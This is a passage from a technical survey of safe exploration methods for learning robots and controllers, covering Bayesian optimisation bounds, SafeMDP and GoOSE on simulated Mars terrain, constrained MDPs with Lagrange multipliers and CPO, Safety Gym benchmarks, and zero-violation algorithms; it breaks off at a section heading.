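A norm bound that the data have not contradicted can still be too low, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and their norms have no upper limit. Estimating the norm therefore requires an additional assumption, for instance that the unknown function resembles a randomly generated family of functions. Replacing an unknown number with an assumption about what is typical is an improvement, because users can compare the assumption with data as the run proceeds. The estimate is least reliable during the early trials, which all lie near the safe seed, where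 even a complicated function can look simple. The simulations with a norm bound of 2.5 instead of 10 show what can happen when an estimate is four times too low.

### Borrowing knowledge from related tasks

Engineers can estimate the kernel and the prior function from data on similar machines instead of guessing them. A manufacturer that has tuned many cars of one model knows how quickly wheel slip usually rises, and can build this into the Gaussian process for the next car. Stenger and colleagues call this multi-task Bayesian optimisation, which uses knowledge from one task in another. They find it rare in robotics and control, but mention a 2024 study by Lübsen and others that combines it with safety constraints.

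The safety argument then depends on the new task being like the old ones. Engineers can partly test this by leaving out one earlier machine at a time, learning the prior from the others and checking whether the confidence bounds contain the results from the machine they left out. This test is much more concrete than debating RKHS norms, but showing with 95% confidence that the bounds fail for fewer than 1% of machines would take 299 representative machines without a failure.

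The race car's prior function was an informal version of this idea, based on experience from manual driving. It failed because the car behaved differently under autonomous control. Formal learning would not necessarily have helped, because the earlier data would have come from the same kind of driving. A new tyre, track or controller can make a machine behave differently from all earlier ones, and this is often why it needs tuning.

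### Learning the noise limit from samples

The valid $\beta$ also depends on $R$, and LoSBO depends on $E$. Real noise can have rare, very large errors and be stronger at some settings than at others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* is named after the scenario approach, which derives limits from samples instead of an assumed distribution.

In the simplest form of the method, an engineer repeats a measurement at a safe setting and records how far each result is from the true or average value. With 459 independent samples, the engineer can be 99% confident that at least 99% of future errors will be no larger than the largest one in the sample. This holds for any noise distribution. The engineer has to assume that the samples are independent and that later noise will resemble them, and can check both assumptions by collecting more data.

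However, a limit that covers 99% of errors is not enough for a whole run. Over 50 trials, the chance that at least one error exceeds it could be as high as 39%. Covering all 50 with 99% probability requires a limit that each error exceeds at most 0.02% of the time, and the same method then needs about 23,000 samples. This is feasible for a sensor that takes 100 readings per second, but not when each sample is a lap, a flight or a patient's report. Better knowledge of the noise also does not limit the function itself, so a bound on its norm or slope is still necessary.

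One lap at a factor of 0.5 showed high wheel slip because the car had started from a standstill, a kind of noise that ordinary samples would miss. The error was on the safe side because it made a harmless setting look dangerous. But the algorithm does not retry such settings, and the 2019 paper warns that an outlier of this kind can block further exploration. If a faulty sensor had reported too little slip, the error would have been dangerous.

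### Adjusting beta during the run

Zhang and colleagues' method caps the fraction of unsafe trials and adjusts the width of its confidence bounds during the run. It mainly requires that the learner can tell after each trial whether it was safe, rather than a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant. Whether a trial was safe is easy to check when a sensor measures the constrained quantity directly.

The method suits limits like the 10% wheel slip on the race car, where a violation was a useful warning and caused no damage. With a permitted violation rate of 0.1, a run of 14 laps could include one unsafe lap. The method does not suit a limit beyond which the car leaves the track, because only errors reveal that its bounds are too narrow.

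## A rover that must be able to get back

An engineer tuning a race car or a drone can switch from any setting to any other between trials, but a rover on Mars has to drive to each new place, and every move changes which moves are possible next. The rover can therefore get permanently stuck in a place that is harmless in itself.

### Safe to enter, impossible to leave

Four squares of ground form a two-by-two block. A and B are side by side at height 3. C, next to B, has height 1, and D is next to both C and A. The rover can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. It can drive from A to B and drop into C, which is flat and harmless, but it cannot climb the two levels back to B. If D has height 2, the rover can return to A through D. At any other height, D is either too high to climb from C or too low to reach A from. If D is equally likely to have any whole-number height from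 1 to 5, dropping into C without knowing D's height has an 80% chance of stranding the rover.

The climbing rule comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). A Markov decision process is the usual model of sequential decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the learner can try whatever it knows least about, because it can always recover. A crashed helicopter cannot recover, and neither can a skier who enters a valley that has no lift. Kim and colleagues explain that in safe reinforcement learning, ergodicity means, more narrowly, being able to move between safe states without passing through unsafe ones.

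### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the assumption into a requirement. Suppose an operator recalls the rover at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy is acceptable only if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\Pr\big(\text{the rover gets from } S_T \text{ to its home state } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\ge\eta .$$

The user chooses the safety level $\eta$. It is normally below 1, because some unlucky sequence of events could nearly always break the machine.

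The rover must use the same return policy for every map that the data still allow. Suppose a valley has two exits, only one passable, and trying the wrong one would destroy the rover. A way out exists, but a rover that cannot tell the exits apart has only a 50% chance of getting home.

Averaging the possible maps is also misleading. Suppose the rover can either always climb a certain slope or never climb it, with equal probability. An averaged model gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, so it predicts that the rover will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, but there is a 50% chance that it never will.

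Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore calculate a lower bound on the probability of return. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty for uncertain moves. In their grid world, the penalty for a move that succeeds on a fraction $p$ of the possible maps is $2p(1-p)$. If the only way home is a slope with $p=0.8$, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt, and the bound $v$ satisfies

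$$v=0.8+0.2\,v-0.32 ,$$

which gives $v=0.6$. The true probability is 0.8, so the method doubles the estimated risk of being stranded. It may reject acceptable moves, but it never overstates the chance of return.

They tested the method in simulation, using elevation data for a 2 by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it could measure heights from a distance. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that run, it removed 2.4 times as much uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps with $\eta=0.98$, and 11 times as much with $\eta=0.7$. Even the strict requirement improved exploration here, because a stranded rover can gather very little new information. Applying the 98% requirement to the averaged model worked as badly as having no requirement.

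The method was slow for its time. Planning each step took about 5.9 seconds at the 98% level, compared with 1.6 seconds without a safety requirement.

### Three conditions for every state

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines SafeOpt's method of certifying safety with the requirement that the rover be able to get back. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes a finite number of states and a known, deterministic transition function, so $f(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The safety function $r(s)$ is unknown, and it must be at least $h$ in every state the rover visits.

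As in SafeOpt, this function has a bounded RKHS norm and a known Lipschitz constant $L$. The rover must also be able to travel between any two states in the safe seed without leaving it. A single safe state where the rover can stay put meets this requirement.

Let $\hat S_{t-1}$ be the states that SafeMDP has cleared for visits so far. A new state must belong to three sets before SafeMDP clears it. One contains the states predicted to be safe, according to SafeOpt's rule:

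$$S_t=\{s:\ \exists\,s'\in\hat S_{t-1},\ l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\}.$$

The state must also be reachable, which here means at most one move from a cleared state:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})=\hat S_{t-1}\cup\{f(s',a):\ s'\in\hat S_{t-1},\ a\in\mathcal A(s')\},$$

where $\mathcal A(s')$ is the list of actions available in $s'$. Finally, the state must be returnable, meaning that a path through states predicted to be safe leads back to a cleared one. SafeMDP finds these states by working backwards. It starts with

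$$R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})=\hat S_{t-1}\cup\{s\in S_t:\ \exists\,a\in\mathcal A(s),\ f(s,a)\in\hat S_{t-1}\},$$

then adds the states one move further away, and continues until it finds no more. With $\bar R^{\text{ret}}$ for the final result, the cleared set becomes

$$\hat S_t=S_t\cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\cap\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1}).$$

On a slope, safety depends on the direction of travel. SafeMDP handles this by adding an artificial state for each move, with its own safety value. In the four-square example, it would allow the drop from B into C only after certifying the climbs from C to D and from D to A. The rover doesn't need to have visited D, because nearby measurements can be enough to certify those climbs.

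Like StageOpt's expansion stage, SafeMDP repeatedly measures the most uncertain expander until all expanders are known to the chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. The rover drives to each selected expander by the shortest safe route.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state along the rover's path is safe, and after at most $t^*$ measurements

$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)\subseteq\hat S_t\subseteq\bar R_0(S_0).$$

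Here $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ contains every state that can be cleared from the seed under the three conditions when the safety function is known to within $\varepsilon$. SafeMDP thus clears every state it can at that accuracy, without clearing an unsafe one. The bound $t^*$ has much the same form as SafeOpt's, but it counts only measurements and not the travel between them, which may take the rover across the whole map.

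One of the paper's NIPS reviewers (2016) asked why a rover must be able to return if it is always in a safe state. If the rover moves to a safe state that has no safe action, its next move breaks the safety limit. If it enters a safe region it cannot leave, such as the floor of a crater, it may never break the limit, but it can no longer explore anything outside.

### A crater on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into 8,400 one-metre squares. The rover, based on the Mars Science Laboratory, could climb slopes of at most 30 degrees. To leave a margin, they set the limit at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of about 47 cm per metre instead of 58. The constraint did not limit descents. The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the area had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could enter but not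 leave.

The researchers compared SafeMDP with a random strategy and with three versions that each lacked one of its parts. Each run ended after 525 iterations or at the first attempted unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| Without the return requirement | Soon got stuck, with no safe route to its next target |
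| Without the slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the slope limit and the return requirement prevent different failures. A rover that respects only the slope limit can drive into the crater, because every step down is within that limit. SafeMDP explored around the crater and left out some safe ground near the edge because it could not certify that ground without more data.

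The test is weaker evidence about how safe SafeMDP would be on unfamiliar terrain. It used one small map, and the researchers had to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. A real rover could not repeat its first drive with better parameters. The researchers also set $\beta$ to 2 instead of the much larger value in the theorem. The paper's formula multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt\beta$, so the confidence bounds may have been only about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

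The reviewers raised the problem of poorly chosen parameters too, and one pointed out that obstacles violate the smoothness assumption. The paper argues that its method needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's, but it doesn't compare the two experimentally, and two reviewers criticised this omission.

Exploring everything is also a poor strategy for a rover with a particular job. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) later tested SafeMDP on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain where the rover earned rewards as it travelled. SafeMDP collected only 34% of the reward earned by a method that knew the rewards and the safe states in advance. This result was expected, because SafeMDP does not try to maximise reward.

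### Learning about safety only where the task needs it

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, addressed this waste with GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary algorithm, called the oracle, which ignores safety. The oracle proposes what to try next, and GoOSE investigates whether it is safe.

GoOSE maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains states that are safe, reachable and returnable even if the safety function is as low as the confidence bounds allow. The optimistic set contains states that could still meet all three conditions. Suppose the safety value at the edge of the explored area lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold is 0, and the value changes by at most 0.1 per metre. The lower bound certifies ground up to 2 metres away as safe, while the upper bound, with an accuracy $\varepsilon$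 of 0.1, leaves ground up to 8 metres away as possibly safe.

The oracle may propose only states in the optimistic set. If its proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE lets the oracle try it. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states outside the safe area by how useful they are for deciding whether the proposal is safe, for example by the length of the best possible path from each one to the proposed state. It finds the highest-ranked states that a good result inside the safe area could certify immediately. It then measures the most uncertain of the safe states that could provide such a result and recalculates both sets.

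GoOSE repeats these measurements until the proposal either enters the pessimistic set or leaves the optimistic one. In the second case, the rover cannot certify the proposal at the chosen accuracy, so the oracle must make another proposal. If a rover has to reach a rock to the east, GoOSE therefore does not measure the slopes to the west unless the route might lead that way.

GoOSE also expands its safe set faster. In each round, SafeMDP adds only states one move beyond its safe set, whereas GoOSE repeats the calculation until it can add no more states. In a chain of 20 states where clearing one is enough to clear the next, SafeMDP needs 19 rounds and GoOSE needs one.

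GoOSE's safety guarantee and worst-case limit on measurements have the same form as SafeMDP's. Some tasks may still require GoOSE to explore the whole reachable area. If every uncertain state has the same rank, its rule for choosing measurements is equivalent to SafeMDP's.

Turchetta and colleagues first used GoOSE for Bayesian optimisation, with GP-UCB as the oracle. On random functions of one and two settings, GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's and StageOpt's. The advantage was greater with two settings, where the safe set has a longer boundary that the other methods explore unnecessarily.

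They then gave a simulated rover the task of finding a safe path to a fixed goal. On 800 artificial maps, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. The Mars test used maps from 16 locations, with four start-goal pairs on each. They also tested SEO, which tries to keep the rover's journey efficient.

| Measure, with SafeMDP at 100% | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding a path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
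| Cost of the exploration journey | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO required by far the least driving, but unlike GoOSE, it does not guarantee that the rover will find a path when one exists. The better choice depends on whether it is more important to limit driving or measurements, although the researchers suggest that GoOSE could consider driving distance when ranking states.

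These experiments hardly tested the ability to return. On the artificial maps, a move was equally safe in both directions, and on Mars the limit applied to the absolute slope. The rover could therefore reverse every safe move, and no crater could trap it as the 2016 crater could. The comparison also measured efficiency and did not count unsafe moves. GoOSE's protection against traps rests on its proof and on the conditions it shares with SafeMDP.

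### When the way back is uncertain

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the rover always arrives where the model predicts. Moldovan and Abbeel report that the Mars Science Laboratory can climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees without slipping, whereas the later tests allowed climbs of up to 25 degrees. On such slopes, a rover may slide sideways into a square that the algorithm has not classified as safe, and a slide at the edge of a crater can be irreversible.

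Chance also makes a fixed list of safe states inadequate, as Moldovan and Abbeel show. Suppose a patch of sand traps the rover on 1% of crossings. The risk is small for one crossing but large for 100, so the sand can't simply be listed as safe or unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement can account for this because it applies to the whole policy.

For some machines, no plan guarantees a return. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions by a Solar-Powered Rover* (2023) models a rover that can have any number of random faults on a drive, so there is always a small chance of enough faults to break any fixed safety limit. The goal is therefore to find the policy with the highest probability of reaching a safe region from wherever the rover is.

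If the transitions are deterministic but unknown, the rover must also learn where its actions lead. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (2019) addresses this case, though Turchetta and colleagues note that it assumes noise-free observations.

A changing environment can close a route after the rover has passed. Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set, so if sand drifts across the only route home, the algorithm still classes that route as safe. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, use a Gaussian process over space and time so that predictions of safety can change. They tested their method in simulation, including on lunar terrain data. But they recognise that the safe area may shrink until the rover has no acceptable move left.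 Their algorithm therefore plans to keep the rover in safe states for as many steps as possible in the worst case, which may only postpone a violation.

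## Simulated robots with a budget for accidents

SafeMDP and GoOSE let a rover enter a state only after certifying it as safe. This is practical on a map with a few thousand squares, but a robot with many joints has far too many states to certify one by one. Researchers who train neural networks to control such robots usually allow accidents as long as their expected total stays within a budget. They test these methods mainly in simulation, where accidents do no harm.

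### Expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step brings a reward and also a cost, which is typically 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Let $r_t$ and $c_t$ be the reward and cost at step $t$ of an episode with $H$ steps, and let $d$ be the budget. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

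Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed making a budget for accidents the standard formulation of safe exploration. They reject the requirement that a robot must always be able to return, because it also forbids good actions that cannot be undone. They also reject subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each accident, since a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), had shown that the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Their simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1 it spent a lot of time outside the zone, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

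A robot can meet a budget for the expected total and still have rare, severe episodes. Suppose two delivery robots have episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 expected steps per episode in a danger area. Robot A spends 20 steps of every episode there. Robot B spends none there in 98% of its episodes, but in the other 2% it drives in at once and stays for all 1,000 steps. Both spend an expected 20 steps per episode in the danger area, so both meet the budget. Over 100 episodes, Robot B has an 87% chance of at least one episode spent entirely in the danger area.

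A learning algorithm may miss Robot B's rare, large costs because it estimates the expected cost from a limited number of episodes. In a batch of 30, Robot B has a 55% chance of incurring no cost at all. One way to expose this risk is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes. Over the worst 5%, this average is 20 for Robot A and 400 for Robot B. Ray and colleagues mention such limits as an extension of the framework, but their experiments use the expected total cost.

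### Raising the price of cost

The most common training method turns the budget into a price. It uses a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each round of training, it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy in round $k$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it.

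Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a danger area, for a reward of 20 and a cost of 65, or around it, for a reward of 12 and a cost of 15. The cost budget is 25, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.0015 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero. In the first round the robot goes through the danger area, and the multiplier rises to $0+0.0015\times(65-25)=0.06$. That route still scores $20-0.06\times65=16.1$, compared with 11.1 for the detour, so the robot keeps using it. The detour scores higher only once the multiplier exceeds 0.16.

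| Round | Price during the round | Route | Cost per episode | Price after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Through | 65 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | Through | 65 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | Through | 65 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | Around | 15 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.165 | Around | 15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.15 | Through | 65 | 0.21 |

With 30 episodes per round, the robot takes 5,850 unsafe steps before it first changes its route. Violations have to come before any change because the penalty for them rises only when measured violations exceed the budget.

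From round 6 on, the robot in the example keeps repeating a cycle in which it goes through the danger area once and around it four times, with an average cost of exactly 25. A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but the correction still lags behind the violation. The budget itself also encourages some danger, because a policy that randomly picks the dangerous route in a fifth of its episodes has an expected cost of 25 and a reward of 13.6, and so counts as better than always taking the detour.

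Achiam and colleagues tried a high initial penalty weight of 1,000 on their simplest robots, which kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. They also doubt that starting high would work in general, because the weight may have fallen by the time the robot discovers a new and more dangerous behaviour. Something similar happened with their four-legged robot, which stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run at around iteration 350. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could increase.

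### Limiting each policy update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, tries to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. It makes only small changes to the policy, so that data from the current one still give a reasonable prediction. Each update maximises the predicted reward under two conditions:

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

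The quantity $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy would. The first condition averages this quantity over the states the current policy visits, so the algorithm can estimate the average from data it already has. The second condition limits how much the new policy's action probabilities can differ, on average, from the current policy's. If they differed too much, the robot would visit different states and the prediction would be unreliable.

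The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, an accident at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start, so accidents late in an episode can use up very little of a discounted budget.

CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it does not have to wait for the multiplier to grow. If the current policy is over the limit and no small change can bring it back within the limit, the next update aims only to reduce the cost.

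The paper proves a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the permitted excess is 140. But a robot that does something unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so with these numbers the theorem rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

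In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, simulated robots ran in circles within a narrow safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit for most of training. The multiplier method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it along the way. To allow for errors, the researchers made most of the tasks stricter by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

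### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing safe exploration methods. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the goal as learners that respect safety constraints while they train, and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

Safety Gym has three robots and 18 environments with safety constraints. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robots have to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The obstacles include danger areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

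The researchers set a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and measured safety in two ways. The final cost is the average cost per episode at the end of training. The cost rate is the total cost throughout training divided by the number of steps, so it also counts the accidents a robot had while learning.

Even a low cost rate allows many accidents. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the budget throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can also obscure frequent accidents early in training. A robot that averages 160 unsafe steps per episode in the first tenth of training and 10 afterwards has the same cost rate as one that averages 25 throughout.

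They tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore safety constraints. They also tested a version of each with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as percentages of PPO's results.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
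| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The multiplier methods ended close to the budget, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. This reversed the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments were harder than the earlier ones. They left out the learned estimate of future danger that CPO used in 2017, so they did not test the complete 2017 method. Each result came from three runs per environment with hand-tuned settings.

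Limiting accidents greatly reduced reward, above all for Doggo. Doggo learned to walk with PPO when training ignored accidents, but it earned almost no reward with PPO plus a multiplier. A robot can stay within an accident budget by barely moving, without learning its task.

Ray and colleagues thought that methods that learn only from fresh experience were fundamentally limited, because they must keep having accidents to learn about them. They expected algorithms that reuse old data or learn a model of the environment to do better.

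### Results on later benchmarks

*GUARD* (2023) built on Safety Gym, as did Safety-Gymnasium, which several papers from 2026 use. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's reward and cost, which leaves out the costs incurred during training. Such a study can show that an algorithm produces a safe policy, but not whether the robot behaved safely while learning it.

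*CRAX* (2026) introduced a faster benchmark with eight environments at three levels of difficulty, and trained its robots for 500 million steps on the first level. PPO with a multiplier, one of the 2019 methods, was safe most often and was the only algorithm tested that met every cost limit on the two harder levels. Some of the others had slightly higher reward but also slightly higher cost. All the algorithms learned only from fresh experience, and most were variants of PPO, so the comparison does not show how the multiplier performs against methods that reuse old data.

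*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such methods in its tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The paper replaces the budget with a survival constraint that depends on danger signals at each step. Its two algorithms had far fewer violations than an unconstrained learner and still earned competitive rewards. However, a survival constraint does not always correspond to a budget of 25, so a robot can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

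Costs can stay far above 25 when the learner has to work out the safety constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that on one Safety-Gymnasium task its method reduced the average cost by 76%, to 70, with a spread of 73. On another task the cost was 57, but the reward was slightly negative.

A learner can avoid new accidents by training only on recorded data, as in *GAS* (2026), but the recordings still contain accidents. For one task with 500-step episodes, the recorded episodes have costs of up to 300. On a real robot, those accidents would have happened during data collection.

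### Exploring with a known safe policy

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) aim to keep every policy within the budget $d$ from the first episode. They assume a known safe policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below $d$. The difference $d-c_0$ is the slack.

A coin toss shows why slack permits exploration. Before each episode, the learner runs an untested policy with probability $q$ and the safe policy otherwise. If no step can cost more than 1, the untested policy costs at most $H$, so the expected cost stays within the budget when

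$$(1-q)\,c_0+qH\le d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\le\frac{d-c_0}{H-c_0}.$$

With 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 and a safe policy that costs 15, the probability $q$ of exploring in an episode can be at most 10/985, or about one episode in 99. If the safe policy costs 24, the learner can explore in at most one episode in 976. As Liaw and Plaut point out, this works only if the cost per step is bounded.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, which applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions, uses its data to do better than a coin toss. It estimates the cost of each action in each state and adds a safety margin that shrinks as the number of visits grows. It runs only the safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the margins, falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and the budget. By then, some slightly different policies also have estimated costs within the budget, even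 with the margins included. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward from all those that meet the budget in this way. Data from each episode can reduce the margins and admit more policies, much as SafeOpt expands its safe set.

The proof mixes the best policy with the safe policy to show that the search does not stall. At first, the best policy may look too dangerous to run alone, but a mixture that runs it with a small probability and the safe policy otherwise fits the pessimistic budget. This probability can grow as the margins shrink. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it knows little about, large enough to make its chosen policy look at least as good as the best one. With little slack, the mixture rarely runs the best policy, so the bonus has to be larger and the algorithm spends more episodes on poor choices.

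### The price in episodes

Even a tiny problem can require a very long wait. Suppose there are ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, with a budget of 3 and a safe policy with a cost of 2. The user permits a 5% chance of failure over a billion episodes. By the paper's formula for the margins, the learner would have to run the safe policy about 140 million times before trying anything else, even if that policy always followed the same path. Halving the gap between the cost and the budget would make the wait about four times as long.

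The wait is only part of the price. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, the total shortfall in reward is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less in a long run. Comparable methods that allow violations have $H^2$ in place of $H^3/(d-c_0)$. In the ten-step example, the bound is therefore ten times as large, and guaranteeing the same average shortfall takes 100 times as many episodes.

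*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds a similar increase in episodes for a weaker guarantee, which lets the learner exceed the budget while it is learning. Its algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and which exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes to find a policy that does not exceed the budget at all, where $\zeta$ measures the available slack. With $H = 10$ steps and $\zeta = 1$, this is again 100 times as many.

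If a safe policy is known to exist but has not been identified, Liu and colleagues can only keep the total violation below a constant, however long the run. Their second algorithm starts with a tighter budget than the real one and gradually relaxes it. It can still violate the constraint in early episodes, and later savings cancel earlier violations in the total. A policy that is 10 over the budget followed by one that is 10 under it counts as no violation, even if the robot injured someone under the first policy.

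*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) covers continuous states without a known safe policy, but its bound on the total violation grows with the number of rounds $K$ as $K^{3/4}$. Halving the bound on the average violation therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound also leaves out the auxiliary runs the method uses to learn how to represent the states. With ten steps per episode, each round takes 21 runs in total, and a real robot could have an accident in any of them.

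*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation result to robots with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. With high probability, every policy run during learning stays within the limits. The method still needs a known safe policy, but if the user doesn't know that policy's cost, the learner can estimate it cautiously. For a self-driving car, the paper suggests using a rule-based controller that keeps to strict speed limits and puts avoiding collisions first. The method can also limit the cost at a single step, but this limit, like the others, applies to the expected cost.

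In all these results, "zero violation" therefore means that no policy has an expected cost above the budget. Robot B would count as safe throughout, even in an episode with 1,000 unsafe steps. Yang and colleagues instead require every state to be safe. Their algorithm starts with a set of possible next states for each action in each state, and allows an action only if the robot can stay safe from all of them. In simulations of classic control tasks, the algorithm enlarged the safe region without a violation. The guarantee holds only if each initial set contains the true next state, so engineers need a reliable description of how wrong their initial model could be.

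## Real robots that learn from their own rollouts

A real robot may not survive even one of the thousands of accidents that a simulated robot can have while it learns. Krause and his collaborators have therefore moved most of the trial and error into a model, which the learner builds from the robot's own rollouts. The learner can try anything in the model, including crashes, but on the real robot it takes only actions that are safe under a pessimistic interpretation of the model.

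The model predicts how the state $s_t$ changes when the robot takes action $a_t$:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t .$$

The dynamics function $f$ is unknown, and $\omega_t$ is random noise. After $n$ episodes, the model gives a prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for every state and action. The plausible dynamics are all functions that stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction.

SafeOpt used the same kind of bounds, but around the result of a whole trial, so a five-second flight gave it one score and one value for each safety constraint. A dynamics model gets 300 examples of how the state changes from five seconds of driving at 60 measurements per second.

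Suppose the model predicts that a small car needs 1.0 metre to stop, with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres and a $\beta$ of 2. The worst plausible stopping distance is 1.6 metres, so the car has to brake at least that far from an obstacle. After more data have reduced the uncertainty to 0.1 metres, the car can wait until it is 1.2 metres away.

### From stability regions to ActSafe

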